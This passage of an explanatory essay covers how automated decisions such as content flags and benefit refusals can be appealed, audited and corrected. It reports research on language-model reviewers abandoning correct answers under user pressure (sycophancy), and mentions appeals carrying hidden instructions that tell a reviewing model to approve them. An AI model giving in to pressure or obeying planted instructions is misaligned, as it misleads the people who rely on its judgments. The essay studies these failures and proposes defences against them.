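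Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had broken a state law requiring insurers to examine claims individually. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Patients rarely know which process rejected their claim, so some may sue over the wrong one.

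By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the two remaining plaintiffs can represent everyone affected. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Do people correct the software?

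Reviewers with enough time may still trust software too much or too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes automation bias, in which people defer to software even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, in which they discount software after seeing it err, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on this, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and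 participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

One group had no AI advice, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, but people were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Participants without advice favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither gender, and those with the generic model favoured men.

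Yet participants did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This can hurt someone who appeals in two ways, because a reviewer can ignore good advice and still absorb the bias in bad advice. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

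People deferred much more in a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified. Without advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Perhaps they deferred more because most of the candidates were equally qualified, which left no obvious reason to disagree. Many appeals are also close calls.

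*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges given a risk assessment of defendants awaiting trial followed its recommendation 70% of the time. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's help than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, because their changes made its predictions worse on average.

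In 2022 Green published a critique of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies required, and that the policies helped governments justify using faulty software. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight worked before they adopted an algorithm. The later experiments mostly support his diagnosis, and his proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on agencies, since an appellant can hardly prove that her reviewer was biased. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), expert testimony currently seems to be the only viable way to prove automation bias.

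However, none of these experiments tested appeals. Participants saw much the same information as the software and had no letter explaining what it had got wrong. People seem more useful when they know something the software doesn't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to help students. Roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm did not have. Similarly, Tomas is more likely to correct a mistake if he reads Ines's explanation before he sees the software's verdict.

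### When a second model counts as a second opinion

A second model never gets tired, and it could read every appeal for a small fraction of the cost of staff. But it helps only if it gets right the cases that the first one got wrong. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the figure is higher. With e for each reviewer's error rate and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together:

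share of cases both get wrong = e² + ρ·e·(1 − e)

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong, per 1,000 cases | Share of the first reviewer's mistakes that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 84% |
| 0.56 | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The two middle rows use correlations from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a study in which language models chose the better of two answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was wrong 64% of the time. Errors by leading models and small open ones had a correlation of just 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

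In the first section's example, the software wrongly flagged 49,950 people. A second model with the same false-flag rate of 0.5% and fully independent errors would uphold about 250 of those flags. A second model that repeated 60% of the first model's mistakes would uphold 29,970.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked their wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models tended to make the same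 mistakes even when different companies had built them.

This also affects people who give up on an appeal and apply elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers' choices had been independent.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and found that their votes contained about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes. Some of the models' errors may be defensible, because the sentences were often ambiguous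 and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

The pattern is similar for legal questions, which have clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but it was often outvoted. A decision-maker with several models should therefore treat disagreement as a reason to call in a person, but should not assume that agreement makes a person unnecessary.

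Giving the reviewer new evidence can matter more than using a different model. However many models reread the file on Owen, the would-be football coach, none would find his brother Dave's joking reply, because it isn't in the screening firm's archive. A second review is much more independent once the reviewer has Owen's screenshot and has searched for the original thread.

As in the checks on evidence records, the reviewer should not see the first verdict or the reasoning behind it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises along with wrong suggestions. Two simple kinds of suggestion reduced performance by 11% and 7% on average, but wrong justifications written by another model reduced it by 34%. A reviewing model that first reads a fluent paragraph on why Owen is dangerous could easily be misled in the same way. The firm should compare the two verdicts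 only after the second model has finished. Since an appeal reveals that the software flagged someone, the firm could also mix a few unflagged posts into the cases.

### Reviewers that give in and reviewers that never do

Owen's appeal could mislead the reviewer too. Language models often drop a correct answer when a user objects, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. The models abandoned a right answer 45% of the time on average when given a detailed argument for a wrong one, and 76% of the time when simply told that the answer should be something else.

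When Kim and Khashabi showed eight models both answers side by side and asked them to pick the better one, seven were less likely to switch answers than when the same argument came as a user's reply. GPT-4.1 gave up a right answer in 13% of the side-by-side comparisons and in 24% of cases when the argument came as a reply. An appeal should therefore reach the model in a new session, as a document next to the case for the flag, rather than as the next message in a conversation.

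Newer models still give in when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user argued with each tested model for up to 25 turns.

| Model | Asserted the false claim within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
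| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

In 2% to 8% of conversations, the model did not give the correct answer even at the start. But lack of knowledge does not explain most of the failures, because where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with a model weakening its position. If a platform let people argue with such a reviewer, a persistent spammer might get his account back, while an innocent user who politely explained herself once might not.

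Making a model less likely to give in when challenged can make appeals pointless, because the model may also stop correcting its mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how often small open models gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones after being told that an answer seemed wrong and asked if they were sure. Adjusting one model's internal activity stopped it from giving up any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. In that test, the model had to answer without reasoning first.

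When the same model could write a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. When Lee cut its replies short, it corrected only 12.3%. A company that saves money by limiting the reviewer to a few words may lose most of the corrections. The benefit is not guaranteed, though. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without any argument turned right answers wrong and did not correct wrong ones.

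Lee's figures also lead to a simple rule for when such a reviewer does more good than harm. Let a be the share of appealed flags that are correct, c the share of wrong flags the reviewer corrects, and k the share of correct flags it drops:

net share of appeals improved = (1 − a)·c − a·k

The reviewer fixes more errors than it makes when a, the share of appealed flags that are correct, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of false flags it corrects and k is the share of correct flags it drops. For these rates, the threshold is 76%. If 16% of appealed flags are correct, then out of 1,000 appeals the reviewer corrects 363 false flags and drops 22 correct ones. If 95% are correct, it corrects 22 and drops 129. These rates come from quiz questions, so the rates for real appeals will differ, and the rule counts both kinds of error as equally bad. Still, a company cannot judge a reviewing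 model without knowing what share of appealed flags are correct.

A company can test whether a model responds to evidence or to pressure by writing two appeals against the same flag. One contains a new fact that can be checked, such as a link to Dave's reply, and the other only insists that the flag is wrong. A good reviewer reverses the decision only for the first. The company should publish the reversal rate for each kind of appeal over several hundred such pairs, because a model that always reverses would look excellent if only the first rate were published, as would a model that never reverses if only the second were.

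### Letting a model grant appeals but not refuse them

If neither people nor models are reliable alone, a decision-maker can divide the work between them. In Trust or Escalate, an approach Kohli mentions, a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. This is risky for appeals because a model can be confident only because it is missing information, as with Owen's post. Another option is to let the model grant appeals but never refuse them, so that a person reviews every case before it is refused.

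How much this saves depends on what share of the appeals are justified. The table compares two situations from the previous section, one in which most appeals are justified and one in which most are not. It assumes that the model grants 60% of justified appeals and 10% of unjustified ones, and that staff spend ten minutes on each remaining appeal.

| | Most appeals justified | Most appeals unjustified |
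|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 5,185 | 23,500 |
| Justified appeals the model grants | 2,997 | 2,700 |
| Unjustified appeals the model grants | 19 | 1,900 |
| Left for staff | 2,169 | 18,900 |
| Staff hours | about 360 | 3,150 |
| Staff hours without the model | about 860 | about 3,920 |

In the first situation, the model saves more than half of the work and makes almost no harmful mistakes. In the second, it saves only a fifth of the work, and about two in five of the people it reinstates did break the rules. The design therefore works best where the original software is bad, in which case the company might do better to fix it.

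The division is fairer than automatic refusal, but people who write well, or have a chatbot write for them, would probably get their accounts back within seconds while others waited for a person. A mistaken grant can also hurt someone else. If the platform removes a man's threat against Ines and a model grants his appeal, the threat goes back up. When someone else's safety is at stake, a person should decide whether to grant or refuse the appeal. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires staff to supervise the model's grants even when nobody's safety is at stake.

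Staff would also know that every appeal reaching them was one the model had declined to grant. In the second situation, only about 10% of those appeals are justified, compared with 19% of all appeals, so a moderator may get used to refusing and stop reading carefully. The platform could mix in 1,000 unmarked appeals that the model would have granted. Reviewing them would take about 170 hours and would also show how often staff disagree with the model's decisions to grant.

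Abuse is the most serious problem, because violators can try different wordings until one works. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 41% of the time. An appeal can also contain hidden instructions telling the model to approve it. The platform should allow one automatic attempt per flag and let the model grant an appeal only on a specific ground that a separate check confirms, such as a link to the original thread. These limits would send more cases to staff and reduce the savings, but even without a model, two or three people could read all 23,500 appeals in a year.

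## Audit sampling: finding errors that nobody reports

Better reviewers help only the people who appeal. In the original example, 44,955 of the 49,950 people the software wrongly flagged never appealed, so no reviewer would see their cases. A decision-maker can still estimate how many people were wrongly flagged by re-examining a few hundred flags chosen at random. Unlike an overturn rate, this estimate does not depend on who appealed.

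### Drawing and judging the sample

The auditor starts by defining the population, for example every flag that the software made in March under one version of one rule. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three Meta employees, call such a population a slice in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* and warn that comparing figures from different slices produces false findings. The list must include every flag in the population, even those on posts that have since disappeared. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the share of tweets still available fell by about 2% a month for the first 18 months. A company that wants to audit its flags later should therefore store the text of each post when it flags it.

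A computer then picks, say, 400 flags at random, each with the same chance of being chosen. Reviewers should not see the software's verdict, because it can sway them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this weakness in its own audit, where the form showed reviewers the model's answer. As with appeals, the auditor should also mix in perhaps 100 unflagged cases and leave them out of the calculation.

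Two people judge each case separately, and a third decides where they disagree. If each person errs in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the first two disagree in 18% of cases and the final answer is wrong in 2.8%. But people with the same training will often misread the same ironic post, so the true error rate will be higher. The audit takes about 1,090 readings, or 180 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 9,900 hours for reading every flag once.

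Reviewers who see only the file will still miss errors like the one about Owen, the would-be football coach. So for part of the sample, the auditor could write to the people assessed and ask for their side.

### What 400 cases can show

Suppose the reviewers find that 336 of the 400 flags are false, or 84%. With p̂ for that share and n for the number of cases, the usual 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

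which gives 84% plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, or about 80% to 88%. Of the 59,450 people flagged, then, between roughly 47,800 and 52,100 did nothing wrong. If the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

The size of the population hardly affects the margin of error. A sample of 400 from 59 million flags would give almost the same margin, so sampling suits systems that judge people in enormous numbers. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many cases.

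The formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, under which the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n if a sample of n cases contains no errors. If 1% of flags were wrong, an auditor would have a 4.9% chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row. A clean sample of 300 therefore makes rates much above 1% unlikely, but it doesn't rule out 1%. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months in early 2026, and 1% of those would be 114,000 accounts.

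### Small groups and missed offenders

A simple random sample gives little information about small groups. Suppose 2% of a platform's flags are on posts in Maltese, and 40% of those flags are wrong because the software handles Maltese poorly. A sample of 400 flags would include about eight on Maltese posts. If three of those eight were wrong, the true error rate for Maltese posts could be anywhere from 9% to 76%.

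Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the flags into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate sample from each.

| Language of the post | Share of all flags | Cases drawn | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 2% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Other | 98% | 400 | 18 | 4.5% |

The Maltese rate now has a margin of about seven points. To get the rate for the whole platform, the auditor weights each stratum by its share of all flags:

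0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 4.5% = 5.2%

Dividing the 98 errors by the 600 sampled cases would give an error rate of 16%, three times too high, because Maltese makes up a far larger share of the sample than of the platform. An auditor could also stratify by rule, by the model's confidence or by the severity of the consequence. But each extra stratum needs its own few hundred cases, and a company can only sample groups it can identify. It may know which language a person writes in but not whether she is autistic.

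Random sampling is a poor way to find offenders whom the software missed. In the original example, 500 of the 9,940,550 unflagged people had broken the rule, or about one in 20,000. A sample of 400 has a 2% chance of including at least one of them, and reading 20,000 cases to find one would take more than 3,300 hours. Sampling heavily from people who scored just below the threshold is more efficient.

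User reports also help, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. If the software correctly flagged 9,500 people and user reports revealed another 100 that it missed, it caught at most 9,500 of 9,600, or 99%. This is only an upper limit, and the true figure in the example is 95%.

### When the reviewers are wrong too

Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which had affected how people labelled the samples. A measured error rate can also change because reviewers label samples differently, even if the software stays the same.

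If the auditor knows how often reviewers err, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, can adjust for it. Let w be the true share of flags that are wrong, s the share of wrong flags that reviewers recognise, and t the share of correct flags that they confirm. The share they will report as wrong, m, consists of wrong flags they recognise plus correct flags they misjudge:

m = s·w + (1 − t)·(1 − w)

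*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true share:

w = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

The 84% above is the result with perfect reviewers. If reviewers instead recognise 90% of wrong flags and confirm 95% of correct ones, they will report about 306 of the 400 as wrong, or 76.5%. The correction gives (0.765 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 84% again.

The auditor has to estimate s and t from cases with known answers, and there are usually few of these. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a program that judged whether two criticisms of a scientific paper were similar. The program had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. At those rates, the correction gives a negative number whenever the program calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, so the researchers set such results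 to zero.

Corrected figures often fall below 0% or above 100% when errors are rare or there are few test cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were below zero because the correction relied on only three examples of one kind. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores for language models exceeded 100%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when s + t − 1 is small, which means the reviewer does little better than guessing. An auditor should therefore publish the raw figure next to the corrected one.

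The correction also cannot fix errors in the answer key. If everyone who learned the rulebook treats joking threats as real, the "known" answers will contain the same error.

### Adding a model's labels to a few human ones

A company may want a language model to do the audit, since it can read all 59,450 flags overnight. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the conversations of automated agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen correction did not help, because it cannot turn a count of zero into a positive number. Overall, the model recognised only about one in five of the types of defect that people had found.

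Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the model without trusting it. The model labels every flag, people label a small random sample, and the auditor uses that sample to measure how far off the model is:

estimate = model's average on the flags nobody read + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a second model marks 78% of the flags as wrong. On the 400 flags that people also read, it marks 79% as wrong and they mark 84%, so its figure is five points too low. Adding those five points to 78% gives an estimate of 83%. If the model and the people disagreed on only 32 of the 400 flags, the margin of error shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.7, as if people had read about 690 flags without the model.

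A poor model can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. If the two disagreed on 80 cases, for example, the margin would grow to 4.4 points. Newer versions of the method therefore multiply the model's labels by a number, λ, which the auditor can set anywhere from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (using it fully). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's labels are biased, and that a good choice of λ never makes it less precise than human labels alone. But *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that uninformative predictions save no human work. A second model that repeats most of the first one's mistakes would therefore be of little use.

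The cases that people review must still be a random sample. If they come from appeals, the method will measure the model's bias on the wrong population. It also treats the human labels as the truth, so it doesn't correct for reviewers' errors.

An accurate overall estimate does not justify a company using the model's labels to decide individual cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a language model checked whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. Compared with human labels, it made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Because these partly cancelled out, the 24 wrong labels shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

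### What platforms report about themselves

In 2019 a group of experts commissioned by Facebook called on it to publish precision and recall (the share of violations that a system finds). They warned against using reversal rates as the only public measure of accuracy, according to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Meta published its first global precision figures in December 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that people label samples of removed content, and that two may check the same item, with a third breaking ties. It doesn't give the sample size or the share of items that get a second check.

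The DSA requires large platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in the EU. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the second half of 2025, the first period with a common reporting template. Some of these figures are below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
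|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because nearly all posts break no rule. Its precision is higher than the roughly 90% that Meta reports worldwide. The two precision figures cover different decisions, but the gap shows how much precision depends on which decisions are counted.

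TikTok's recall of 93.8% may leave out violations that nobody found, because Social Media Today reports the same number as the share of violating content that TikTok's software dealt with without human review. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and the fall to 91.8% probably reflects a new definition rather than worse software. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it presumably has an unusual definition too.

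Platforms were supposed to break the figures down by language, which would have revealed a problem like the one with Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither.

Claims about newer systems are even less detailed. In November 2026 Meta said that its more advanced AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they shouldn't have. Meta's averages and its employees' complaints could both be accurate, since an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse. Separate figures for each language would help show whether that happened.

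### Independent audits of platforms

The DSA also makes very large platforms pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm. Sekwenz and colleagues examined the first reports. The accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, Instagram and several others, typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250. If it found exceptions, it tested at least 15 more. KPMG drew random samples whose size depended on the risk, and Deloitte sometimes relied on its auditors' judgment instead of statistics. One test in Deloitte's audit of the online shop Zalando covered 16 notices.

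If auditors check 25 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be around 12%, by the rule of three. Such a small sample may be adequate for testing whether a company follows a procedure, such as answering complaints on time, which is what auditors use it for. But it cannot prove that the company's moderation decisions are mostly right, though people may take a clean audit as proof of that. Sekwenz and colleagues want auditors to draw samples designed for each risk, have at least two people judge every item against a written codebook, and refer disagreements to a supervisory team.

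### Audits of refused benefits

US unemployment offices have a much older system of this kind. Each week, states draw random samples of refused claims from three lists, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. One list covers refusals based on a person's past earnings, another covers refusals based on how they left their job, and the third covers refusals for other reasons. Independent investigators examine the sampled claims. Many refusals involve staff as well as software, so the results measure the whole process.

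A specimen report that the U.S. Department of Labor published for an invented state, "ZZ", shows how the results look.

| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Cases checked | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past earnings | 24,304 | 128 | 11.55% ± 5.95 |
| Leaving the job | 29,674 | 131 | 0.76% ± 1.48 |
| Other | 63,255 | 132 | 11.78% ± 5.92 |

Weighting the three rates gives about 10,500 wrongful refusals, or 9% of the total, from 391 checks. The middle row has one error in 131 cases, and its interval extends below zero, another sign that the usual formula works badly when errors are rare. The investigators would have identified about 30 of the 10,500 people by name.

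The programme is mandatory for states. But *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights group NELP, quotes the programme's purpose, which is to "identify system-wide problems, so that when corrected, future errors can be prevented". That will help future applicants more than those already refused.

A similar audit covers SNAP, the US food benefit programme. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reports an error in 44.5% of the cases in which states denied, ended or suspended benefits in fiscal year 2023. That figure also counts late decisions, unclear notices and faulty procedures, so it is not the share of households that should have received benefits. For 2024, the agency's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives error rates of 18.4% for Idaho and 82.3% for Georgia.

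States face much stronger pressure over a different measure, the payment error rate, which covers households that receive too much or too little. It was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, against a threshold of 6%, according to USDA (2026). As a result, 36 states may have to start paying part of the cost of benefits in fiscal year 2028, says APHSA, which represents state agencies. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) calls this "a textbook case of bad incentives", because the system punishes payment errors without rewarding states for ensuring that eligible people get benefits. Wrongly refusing a household does not add to the payment error rate, because the household receives no payment. The penalty may also be too blunt, since four of the states that APHSA surveyed said they might have to pause or leave the programme if they could not absorb the cost.

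Checking a random sample does not by itself improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent decisions back.

### Turning a bad result into action

An auditor can estimate from a sample how many people the software misjudged, but can identify only those in the sample. In the original example, the auditor knows the names of 336 wrongly flagged people and knows there are about 49,600 more. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a similar estimate, a count of wrongful removals that does not list them. To help the misjudged people outside the sample, the company has to act on flags that nobody has reread, and it is more likely to do so if it has committed to it beforehand.

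Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms announce an error budget, the share of wrong decisions they will tolerate in a given slice. A platform can sometimes tell that it has exceeded the budget without taking a sample, because successful appeals set a minimum for the number of errors. In the original example, reviewers reversed 4,995 of 59,450 flags, so at least 8.4% were wrong. If the company had promised no more than 5%, it has broken its promise, regardless of who appealed. This assumes that reviewers reversed flags because the flags were wrong and not out of goodwill, but the conclusion would hold even if 40% of the reversals were undeserved. A reversal rate below 5% would not show that the company had kept its promise, because appeals can miss most errors, as they did in this example, where 84% of flags were wrong.

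A company with a 5% budget could adopt rules like these for every stratum:

| 95% interval for the share of wrong flags | Response |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 5% | Carry on, and sample again next month |
| Includes 5% | Draw more cases, and have staff confirm each new flag until the result is clear |
| Entirely above 5% | Suspend automatic penalties, and have staff read every flag in the stratum |
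| Entirely above 20%, with too many flags to read | Reverse them all, except where someone may be in danger |

The 20% follows from the software's flagging threshold of 0.8, which implies that one false flag is as bad as four missed violations. If a share w of its flags is wrong, keeping them all does harm in proportion to 4w and reversing them all does harm in proportion to 1 − w, so reversal is better once w exceeds 20%. At 84%, reversal would clear 49,950 innocent people and let off 9,500 who broke the rule. A company that found this unacceptable would have to hire the five or six people needed to read the flags within a year.

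Strict rules have drawbacks. Suspending automatic penalties for posts in Maltese would protect people from false flags but leave threats in Maltese online for longer. False alarms also become likely when a company tests many strata. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40% with 20 strata and 92% with 100. A company can easily undo a suspension, so it should suspend penalties at the first alarm but draw a second sample before reversing thousands of decisions.

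The law requires much less than this. A platform that gets a negative DSA audit must take corrective measures and report on them, but the DSA does not define accuracy or require the platform to set an error target in advance. A platform may even calculate accuracy from appeals, and can then improve the figure by granting fewer of them.

### Who controls the audit

Operators usually choose the sample, the standard and the threshold, so they can arrange to pass the audit. Agarwal and colleagues accept this criticism and say that someone outside the organisation should fix these choices in advance. If a rule penalises a company only when an audit proves that its error rate is too high, a small sample helps the company. For example, if 3 of 25 sampled flags are wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 31%, so the audit has not proved that the rate is above 5%.

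The second row of the table above removes that advantage, because the company must pay staff to confirm flags until it can show that the error rate is below 5%. Showing this would take at least 59 cases, even if all of them were correct.

An outsider can also draw the sample. The company could give a regulator a complete numbered list of its flags, and the regulator could pick numbers at random and demand the matching files. In the food benefit audit, outsiders check the judging. According to the Texas television station FOX 4, states review about 50,000 household files a year for payment errors, and the federal department reviews about half of them again.

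The target threshold is harder to police because a company that fears missing it can choose an easy one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish the targets they use internally and explain any changes. As Meta employees, they have an interest in how strict such rules become, but this rule would limit their employer's freedom.

An outside auditor who applies the company's standard can find only the decisions that depart from it. If the rule is that every message containing "I'll kill you" is a threat, the auditor will count Owen's flag as correct, even after seeing his brother's reply.

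## Correcting everyone affected, including those who never complain

When a system misjudges thousands of people for the same reason, a single well-founded complaint can reveal the fault, and the decision-maker can then look for everyone else affected. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, governments instead left people to contest their cases one by one, for years. Their programmes used fixed rules or simple statistical models rather than today's AI, and harsh laws and staff decisions caused part of the harm. But an organisation correcting a language model's mistakes would face much the same tasks.

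### MiDAS: fraud findings by default

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 it began using software called MiDAS to find fraud. MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with their employers' wage records. It could spread a quarter's wages evenly across all its weeks, so someone who lost a job mid-quarter might appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

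The software then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If nobody answered within about ten days, it recorded the case as fraud and demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The burden of proof was therefore on the claimant, who might not know about the accusation. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, some from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

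By August 2015, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). A fuller review in 2017 found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of roughly 22,600 others in which staff had taken part.

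Appeals did not stop MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, because few people could use them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 so poor that people could not appeal in time. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, which was a very good reason to check the findings that nobody appealed.

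The agency ended fully automated findings in 2015, and a federal lawsuit by a trade union, a legal charity and several claimants led to a settlement in 2017. The agency agreed to review old cases, notify people of accusations and give them time to respond. Even then it was slow to stop collecting. The agency was taking a quarter of the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker. It took another $196 the day after the settlement, although a judge had ordered it to suspend collection three weeks earlier, according to Bridge Michigan.

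The agency refunded about $21 million. Compensation for the harm took much longer, because the state fought the claim up to its Supreme Court, which ruled against it in 2022. The parties then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The software had accused about 40,000 people, but the lawyers' list of eligible people had only about 8,100 names, according to the AI Incident Database. People were eligible only if the state first took their money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the suit began. For many of the others, the deadline to bring a claim had passed before they knew they had been accused.

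### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Suppose Mei earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The tax office's records showed only that she earned A$26,000 that year. The system divided this by 26 fortnights and concluded that she had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the false debt is

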